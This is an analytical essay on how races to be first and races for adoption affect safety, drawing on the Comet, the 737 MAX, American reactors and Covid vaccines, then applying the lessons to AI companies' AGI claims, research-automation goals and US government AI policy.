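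One Comet had already broken up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people. Another broke up near Elba in January 1954, killing 35. BOAC stopped flying the Comet, and de Havilland modified every part it could imagine causing the crash. It left the cabin unchanged because the fatigue test seemed to have ruled out a cabin failure. Flights resumed on 23 March, before anyone knew the cause, and 16 days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized the cabin, which burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights.

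The inquiry found nobody negligent. De Havilland had done more testing than the rules required, so the Comet is poor evidence that racing to be first makes companies skip known precautions. The race probably did harm by putting the Comet into service before engineers knew that pressure cabins needed fatigue tests. They would have known two years later, though de Havilland might still have used the wrong test section. The decision to resume flights is harder to defend. By then de Havilland had already won the race to be first, and the pressure came from adoption, because BOAC needed its fleet back.

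The Boeing 707 entered service with Pan Am on 26 October 1958. A redesigned Comet had carried passengers across the Atlantic three weeks earlier, but being first again did de Havilland little good. De Havilland built 114 Comets, while Boeing built 1,010 of the 707 and its relative, the 720. Boeing had designed the 707 so that if one part of the structure cracked, others would carry the load. De Havilland had instead relied on calculating how long each part would last. Safety was only part of the 707's appeal, since it also carried many more people over longer distances.

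The runner-up in this race could learn from the leader's accidents because the British government paid to recover the wreckage from the sea and published what it found. From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin they had not already used for strength tests.

### The 737 MAX

Fifty years later, Boeing was itself under pressure. In December 2010 its European competitor Airbus launched the A320neo, which put new engines on an existing airliner and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The fullest account of Boeing's response is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records.

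In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, and that Boeing should probably build a new plane instead. That spring the head of American Airlines called Boeing to warn that he was about to buy hundreds of planes from Airbus. Within months Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. One analyst estimated that this would cost $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane, and it would also be quicker. By the end of August Boeing had commitments for 496 of the planes, which became the 737 MAX.

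The new engines were too large for the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made the plane more likely to pitch upward in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of the nose to the airflow, but Boeing let MCAS act on a reading from just one. On 29 October 2018, a false reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

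The House committee found many signs that Boeing was rushing and cutting costs. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the plane's electronics to save money. Managers also kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the manager of the program called an "excitement generator". It counted down to the day they would first switch on the plane's power, and later to its first flight, so a race for adoption can evidently include races to milestones.

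But the pressure that did most damage came from the buyers. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to move to the MAX without time in a simulator, which is expensive. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA insisted on simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this one contract. Avoiding simulator training became a design objective, with several consequences:

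- In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because if they called it new "there may be a greater certification and training impact".
- That year, managers rejected a backup measure of airspeed, partly because it might have required simulator training.
- In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing of the change.

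In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about this test.

The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by early 2020. Assuming simulator training would have prevented them, which is uncertain, G is $200 million to $400 million and C is $19 billion, so avoiding the training was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than 1% to 2%. The true figure was far higher. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, MAX planes could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Boeing had a strong financial reason to be careful, but its managers wrongly thought the danger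 was negligible, and schedule pressure gave them little reason to reconsider.

The race was not the only cause. Lion Air's plane had a badly calibrated secondhand sensor, and its previous crew had not fully reported the trouble they had with it. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, 39% of whom said in an internal survey that they perceived "undue pressure". Airbus was in the same race and had no comparable disaster, partly because the A320 stands higher off the ground and could take large engines more easily. Boeing, unlike Airbus, had also fallen behind. Even so, the MAX shows that a race for adoption can make a company give up safety even when no title is at stake, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

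Buyers did not correct the problem quickly either. Boeing's share price was $383 three weeks before the first crash and $440 nine days before the second. Airlines kept flying the MAX during the five months between the crashes, and the FAA let them. Even after regulators grounded it, many airlines kept their orders because Airbus had sold its production for years ahead and the airlines had built their fleets and training around the 737.

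### American reactors

The companies that sold nuclear reactors in the United States in the 1960s were also racing for market share. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price competitive with coal. Westinghouse, its main competitor, made similar offers, and both companies lost a lot of money on these early contracts to establish themselves. The approach worked, and electric utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967.

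Reactors increased in size faster than operators gained experience running them. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, ordered two reactors of about 1,100 megawatts each, when the largest commercial reactor in the country produced less than 300. Larger plants promised cheaper electricity, so a manufacturer that waited for several years of results from a medium-sized plant would have lost orders to competitors that did not wait.

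Larger reactors also posed a different danger. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and it can melt if cooling fails. Engineers had expected the building around a small reactor to contain melted fuel, but by 1966 the government's safety advisers doubted that the buildings around the largest reactors could do so. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, decided to rely more on emergency systems that would flood the fuel with water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the water did not reach the simulated fuel. The tests did not prove that a full-sized system would fail, but utilities had by then ordered dozens of large reactors that depended on such systems. The AEC tightened its rules in 1973, after long public hearings.

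Congress had meanwhile reduced what an accident could cost the industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total compensation for any one accident to $560 million and made the government responsible for most of it. Without this law, private companies might not have built reactors. But the law also left any harm to a plant's neighbors beyond that amount out of C.

Nearly all of these reactors used ordinary water, which engineers call light water, both to cool the fuel and to sustain the nuclear reaction. The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), argued that this design won for reasons that had little to do with its merits. The US Navy had chosen it for submarines and spent heavily on developing it, so it had a long head start when utilities began to want reactors. Companies learned from each plant how to build the next one more cheaply, and other designs could not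 catch up, which economists call *lock-in*. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-cooled reactors the standard, according to a book quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, but the last sale was in 1967.

Lock-in matters for safety because it weakens buyers' threat to go elsewhere. If a popular design turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the alternatives may have disappeared. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a post on a philosophy blog, asserts that light-water reactors blocked designs that were "both safer and more economical". This is hard to establish because nobody built enough of the alternatives to find out. One American utility built a gas-cooled reactor at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, but closed it after ten years because it was so unreliable. The history does show that a race for adoption can settle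 on a design before anyone has compared its safety with that of its competitors.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the fuel melted. Little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there had made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so, and most operators of its reactors did not know about the problem.

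The utilities responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant, circulates reports of near misses, and grades the plants in front of the industry's chief executives. The utilities' insurance also came to depend on membership. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that competitors submitted to this because each believed another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them and close its own plants. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s, though stricter government rules also contributed.

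INPO is probably the best example of an industry improving safety to keep its technology in use. But the race to sell reactors was over by then, since new American orders had dried up about five years before the Three Mile Island accident, according to Atomic Insights. The utilities were protecting plants they had already paid for, and most were local monopolies, so they could admit mistakes to each other without losing customers. Companies racing for market share would find it harder to focus on protecting what they already had and to admit mistakes to each other. INPO's private criticism also had limits. It had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but little changed until the government shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty.

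### Two races for a vaccine

In 2020, governments and companies ran both kinds of race at once with Covid-19 vaccines. On 11 August, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first Covid-19 vaccine. The Gamaleya Institute in Moscow had tested it on only 76 people, and the large trial that would show whether it worked had not begun. Russia's sovereign wealth fund, which paid for the vaccine, named it Sputnik V after the satellite, and the fund's director called the achievement "a Sputnik moment". China had approved a vaccine for its soldiers in June, so people could dispute Russia's claim to be first, as they could with a claim to have built the first AGI.

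According to CBS News' *Drugmakers vow to hold off on COVID-19 vaccine*, the Trump administration was also pressing for a vaccine that fall, and many people suspected that it wanted one before the November election. The German broadcaster DW reported that the FDA, the US drug regulator, had already damaged its reputation by allowing the use of hydroxychloroquine and blood plasma, decisions that experts criticized for lack of evidence.

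On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, jointly pledged to seek approval only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study", a large trial (Owen Dyer, *Covid-19*, BMJ news report). The pledge also covered emergency authorization, a faster route that requires less evidence (Mezher, 2020, *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions*). The Gamaleya Institute did not sign. As the companies published the pledge, news broke that AstraZeneca had paused its trial because a volunteer had fallen ill.

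KPBS (2020) reported that the stated aim was to bolster public confidence. A vaccine earns little if people refuse it, and Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely take one had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September. Fear of lawsuits explains little of the companies' behavior, because a US law protected makers of pandemic vaccines from nearly all such suits. The companies were trying to keep doctors and patients willing to use their vaccines, and probably their other drugs too.

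The pledge was a smaller sacrifice for the companies than it might seem. The FDA had said in June that it would expect large trials anyway, and in October it asked for about two months of safety data on at least half of the volunteers. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, six days after the election, and applied for authorization on 20 November, once it had those data. Governments had also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. As with Apollo, the money saved time by letting work proceed in parallel, so the companies could manufacture doses while the trials went on.

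All the leading vaccines turned out to work:

| Vaccine | First authorization | First results from a large trial | Efficacy in the first full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V | Russia, 11 August 2020 | 11 November 2020 | 91.6% |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Britain, 2 December 2020 | 9 November 2020 | 95% |
| Moderna | United States, 18 December 2020 | 16 November 2020 | 94.1% |
| AstraZeneca | Britain, 30 December 2020 | 23 November 2020 | 70.4% |

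These percentages come from trials in different places that counted cases differently, so small differences between them mean little. In May 2021 scientists pointed out inconsistencies in Sputnik V's published data. The developers called them typing errors and did not release the full records. But a study of national records in Hungary, which used Sputnik V alongside the Western vaccines, found that it protected people about as well as Pfizer's. Russia's gamble therefore did no obvious medical harm, but that does not make it a good one, since many vaccines fail in large trials.

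Russia also gained very little. It registered its vaccine nearly four months before Britain did, but Moscow opened its vaccination centers on 5 December, only three days before Britain gave its first doses outside trials.

Russia then struggled to get its vaccine adopted. In February 2021 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 62% of Russians did not want Sputnik V and 30% did. By the end of June about one in six Russians had received a dose of any vaccine, compared with more than half of Americans. Abroad, dozens of countries approved Sputnik V, but the European Union never did. The World Health Organization suspended its review after inspectors found problems at a Russian factory.

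Russia's low vaccination rate probably had more to do with distrust of vaccines and government, which was common before the pandemic, than with the early registration of its vaccine. Such distrust was also common in Bulgaria, which used the Western vaccines and followed European rules, yet had fully vaccinated fewer than 30% of its people by the end of 2021, compared with more than 40% in Russia. The effect of the pledge is also hard to isolate. The share of Americans willing to be vaccinated recovered to 60% in November, but by then the election had passed and Pfizer and Moderna had announced excellent results. The vaccines show more clearly that companies that depended on adoption chose to wait for evidence, while the Russian government registered its vaccine without waiting because it wanted to be first.

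### When adoption pressure protects safety

These cases differ in how much buyers could find out and what they could do about it:

| Case | Could buyers see the danger? | Could they switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | Not until planes crashed | Yes, to propeller aircraft |
| 737 MAX | No, Boeing left MCAS out of the manual | Only after years of waiting |
| Reactors of the 1960s | No, nobody had run one so large | Hardly, once they had built a plant |
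| Western Covid-19 vaccines | Largely, from trials and monitoring | Often, to another vaccine |

The AstraZeneca vaccine shows adoption pressure working well. In March 2021 European doctors noticed unusual blood clots in roughly one in every 50,000 to 100,000 recipients, too few for a trial of ordinary size to find. Wide use exposed the danger, but only because health services independent of the manufacturer had recorded who received which vaccine and could trace the cases. Within weeks many governments had stopped giving it to younger people, which they could do because they had other vaccines.

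The effect of a diffusion race on safety also depends on whether the buyer is the person at risk. People who take a vaccine bear most of its side effects themselves. Airlines bought the MAX, and their demand for cheap training made it more dangerous for passengers, who had no part in the contract and mostly didn't know which model they were flying on. A company in a diffusion race gives its customers what they ask for, and they will ask for safety only if an accident would hurt them or cost them money.

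Courts and regulators can make the company pay for harm to outsiders, but it can't pay more than it owns, a limit the legal scholar Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company worth $50 billion loses at most $50 billion, whether its product does $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion, so C stops rising long before the harm does. Adoption pressure is therefore most useful against failures that are common enough for buyers to notice and small enough for the company to survive, as in most of commercial aviation. It is least useful when the first serious failure could also be the largest, because by then it would be too late for the company to learn from it or for customers to leave.

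## What AI companies are racing toward

Like aircraft and vaccine makers, AI companies sell products to customers who can leave. They also say they are trying to build things before anyone else does. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the easiest to study because it once included AGI in the terms of a contract and has publicly set research goals with target dates.

### AGI in a charter and a contract

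In the 2018 charter that defines AGI, OpenAI also worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

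In the formal models' terms, OpenAI was promising to treat second place as nearly as good as first, which would remove most of its reason to hurry. But the promise works only if OpenAI admits that a competitor is close. OpenAI's president now thinks that AGI has arrived, and competitors' models are about as good as OpenAI's. Unless OpenAI thinks none of these competitors cares enough about safety, the promise's condition looks met, yet OpenAI has not stopped competing with any of them.

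Microsoft needed a firmer definition, because its rights depended on it. When it invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the terms from there:

| Date | Who or what would decide | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board, as the company later explained | Microsoft's license would not have covered AGI |
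| 2023 | Whether OpenAI's systems could earn its early investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an independent panel of experts to verify its claim | OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue, and Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

The 2023 definition, which the news site The Information reported a year later, measured AGI by adoption, since a company makes $100 billion by selling products.

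Under the October 2025 terms, which Microsoft (2025) announced, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel agreed that OpenAI had built AGI. Press reports put these payments at 20% of OpenAI's revenue. That comes to $10 billion a year on annual revenue of $50 billion, roughly what OpenAI was earning in late 2026. OpenAI therefore had a reason to claim AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim.

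Six months later the companies dropped the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The change was part of a wider deal that also let OpenAI sell all its products through other cloud companies, so it doesn't prove that the panel would have failed. Still, two companies with good lawyers and a lot of money at stake spent almost seven years trying to define AGI, then chose payment terms that don't depend on a definition.

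### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after that change. Reports differed on what the company had claimed. Some, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), had OpenAI's president announcing AGI. Others, such as Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. Brockman had in fact said several different things:

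- In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that in some ways "we're into the AGI era now". But he was unsure which model would cross "most people's AGI threshold". It might be the previous one, Astra or the next.
- At the launch briefing, he was asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he replied, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
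- On his own opinion he was firmer. "I think we're there," he said, but he left readers to decide for themselves.
- When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in a report that Siegler quotes.

These statements are compatible. Brockman believed that OpenAI had crossed the threshold and expected most people to agree by about the next model, but he was not speaking for the company. NDTV noted that OpenAI's launch documents did not declare AGI. Brockman also came close to admitting that AGI can't be declared when he told Stratechery that people at OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

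Observers disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Information Age reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived", while the ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Astra had just done very well on, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* based its declaration of AGI on criteria its analysts had written down in August 2025.

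The test scores could not settle whether Astra met the charter's definition, which is about paid work. The ARC Prize Foundation's test, ARC-AGI-3, measures reasoning in unfamiliar situations. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with an enhanced set of tools and 66% with the standard set. Both scores are far above the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous best model, but they have little to do with paid work. OpenAI has a test that does, GDPval, which compares AI with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, but the blog Tech Trenches pointed out that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials.

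Brockman's claim seems to have changed very little, whereas the United States founded NASA within a year of Sputnik. No contract depended on the claim, and Microsoft offered Astra to its own cloud customers. Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models that week, probably too soon to be responding to Brockman, and none of them conceded defeat. Investors had already valued OpenAI at more than $852 billion, and it was preparing to list on the stock market. Walsh thought OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. But customers did not rush to OpenAI. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly moved in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarized in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

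This is a weak test of what declaring an AI milestone would do, because Brockman hedged and Astra was only somewhat better than its competitors. A company whose model could do something astonishing that no other could would get plenty of attention without using the word AGI. But the episode suggests that the word has lost most of its value as a prize. Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance. If so, there is less reason to fear that a company will claim victory in round 80 of 100 and skip the last tests, because it would gain hardly anything by doing so.

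### AI that does AI research

Altman had been drawing attention to a different goal for almost a year. In a livestream in October 2025, he said that OpenAI aimed to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The next day, in a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI also wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

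On 6 September 2026, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these figures for its own research staff:

- By mid-August, AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, were running for 3.1 workdays for every day that a person worked.
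- The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.
- Agents succeeded more often in July than in January. But more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.
- Agents did very little high-level planning.

The figures show that researchers were relying heavily on AI, but not that it had passed a test, because OpenAI did not say what success rate an intern needs, and a task of four to eight hours is much shorter than one of a few days. Outsiders know who made the claim and when, but they cannot confirm it. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, which would make later claims like this easier to check.

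OpenAI announced its success in the month it had promised, even though it had paused some training for two weeks that summer to improve security. A goal without a pass mark has slack, as Apollo's deadline did. If OpenAI had promised a particular score on an outside test by September, the pause would have put the goal at greater risk.

The March 2028 goal may be harder to meet just by choosing a convenient definition. When OpenAI announced it, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a system that could deliver large research projects on its own. Meeting the goal would also bring a larger reward than the title of AGI. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. If that is right, the first company to build such a system could use it to pull further ahead, and coming second could be a serious disadvantage.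 Pachocki seems uneasy about this, but OpenAI kept the 2028 date. On the weekend that OpenAI reported its progress, he published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Anthropic publishes similar measurements but has not set a public deadline. By June 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software (Fortune, 2026). In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic's timeline of its own history gives "20XX?" as the date when AI could build its successor. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, puts the chance of AI training a more powerful successor without human help at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according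 to The Decoder. These forecasts are not promises, but they are close to OpenAI's date.

Outsiders have trouble checking Anthropic's progress too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes Anthropic for relying on a survey of its staff, because people are bad at answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. The danger could therefore arrive before any company reaches a milestone of this kind.

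Google DeepMind and Meta have been vaguer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has for years expected AGI around 2030. In May 2025 the company reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a way to cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that its AI systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight", but he didn't define superintelligence or give a date for it.

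### Theorems and rankings

AI companies have some goals that outsiders can check. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The permanent is a number calculated from a square table of numbers. VP ≠ VNP means that no method can calculate it for a large table with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, although fast methods exist for a very similar number, the determinant. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

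OpenAI and Anthropic had already nearly tied once. On 26 October OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and mentioned that Claude had found the main idea on 16 October. That date matters mainly for deciding who was first, since mathematicians can use the result without knowing it.

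These firsts are even easier to confirm than Sputnik was. Both proofs that VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Such checking probably protects quality too. The biologists in Hill and Stein's study could get credit for publishing a rough protein structure, but a proof with a gap fails the check. A company can also announce a theorem without releasing a model, and Anthropic used an internal one for its refutation in October. These races may draw researchers and computing power away from safety work, but they give a company little reason to cut short its pre-release tests.

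Public rankings are less stable. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October, when only selected users could try it. About three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's newest version of Astra was second. A company can confirm its place on a given day but may soon lose it. A different test or set of tools can also change the order, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

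### Customers and revenue

Adoption has no finish line, and measures of it depend on who is counting. Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT has a billion users. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on AI language models and OpenAI had 27%. In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios later reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the $70 billion figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

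A stock-market listing would settle some of these arguments, because listed companies have to publish audited accounts. A listing is also a milestone with a definite date. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list in the fall of 2026, and investors may be more willing to pay for shares in whichever lists first. Their race for adoption therefore includes a race to a milestone, as Boeing's did.

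Gaining users doesn't necessarily push a company to build more powerful AI. Brockman said people who use ChatGPT like a search engine may not benefit directly from a more intelligent model. Customers who use agents do benefit, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can do more of their work. Brockman conceded there was "some truth" to the criticism that OpenAI had been late to agents. As companies compete to sell agents, the race for customers and the race for capability become harder to tell apart.

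### What moves budgets and release dates

Computing power is scarce at AI companies, so what they cut is a better guide to their goals than what they announce. In 2026 OpenAI canceled Sora, its video generator. Brockman said the company was short of computing power and could not prioritize entertainment. In December 2025, after Google had released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health to focus on improving ChatGPT. The Verge reported that OpenAI also brought forward the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December. In both cases OpenAI was trying to win or keep users, and in the second it changed a release date in response to a competitor's product.

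There is no comparable sign that a company has moved a release to claim AGI, announce a theorem or top a ranking. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety tests after finding that it might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. The three goals look mostly like publicity, which may still help with hiring and raising money. The research-intern goal falls somewhere in between. OpenAI was spending heavily on agents for its researchers, but it would have had reason to do so without a deadline.

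Longer-term budgets are different, because companies have to order data centers years before they use them. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said in an interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk for Meta. If superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be out of position. Zuckerberg was already using this milestone to decide how much to spend, although nobody could have confirmed that it existed, let alone when someone would reach it.

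## What governments are racing toward

Governments often describe AI as a milestone race, but most of the targets they set are about adoption. *Winning the Race*, the US government's AI strategy of July 2025, says the country must win this race "just like we won the space race". The reason given in the passage, which Asia Times quotes, is that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Unlike the Moon landing, the moment when one country's ecosystem becomes the largest will not be visible to anyone.

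### Sputnik moments and Manhattan Projects

People have announced a "Sputnik moment" in AI at least twice, once for China and once for the United States. In May 2017, AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go, at a match in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called this China's Sputnik moment in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). Two months after the match, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Officials had begun work on the plan before Ke lost, so the match can't fully explain it. The plan's main numerical targets were for the size of the AI industry, such as 1 trillion yuan by 2030, not for any particular invention.

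The second moment came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. But R1 was not the first model of its kind, since OpenAI had released one four months earlier. R1 alarmed investors mostly because it was cheap and anyone could download it, which are advantages in a race for adoption.

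The clearest official call for a milestone race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every area of thinking, and added that such AI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of that definition describes AGI and the second is closer to superintelligence, so the project would have had two different milestones. The commission asked for multiyear contracts for AI companies and the highest priority for the project's supplies, but neither request concerned safety. Its key findings on Chinese AI cover chips, computing power, models, data and military uses, but don't mention a Chinese project to build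 AGI.

The nearest thing the government has launched is the Genesis Mission. President Trump's order creating it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It did not mention AGI or set a budget. It gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear fusion, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show a new computing platform working on one of them. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the Energy Department aims to "double the productivity and impact" of American research. Scientists would have to use AI widely and well to achieve that, and people could argue for years about whether they had.

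On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. He had first polled his social media followers, and about two-thirds of the more than 50,000 who voted preferred it to "superior intelligence". SI kept AI's legal definition, though the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In December, some agencies were still saying AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order applies the name of a future milestone to every chatbot the government already uses. If anything, that makes superintelligence a worse goal for a race in American politics, because officials can't easily promise to be first to reach something they say they already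 have.

### What American officials count

American officials usually describe winning the AI race in terms of market share. In mid-2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that if American companies had "say, 80% market share" in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. MeriTalk reported that at another event he applied the same 80% to the world's computing power and said that diffusion "is how technology companies win". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said "the metric is market share" in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

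These measures can move in opposite directions. If a company in Malaysia runs a Chinese model on American chips, it raises the American share of computing power and lowers the American share of models. Axios noted that calculating market share is itself a major complication. In 2030 officials will be able to choose whichever measure suits them, so Sacks's target is a less definite milestone than its number and date suggest.

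A government that believed AGI would decide everything within a few years would presumably keep its best chips away from its rival, while one that wanted market share would sell them. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a deep split among American leaders over this choice and notes that Krishnan's measure favors selling to China. The administration later relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Sacks had also come to doubt that one company would pull far ahead of the others. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that five American companies were competing vigorously, though he added that this could change.

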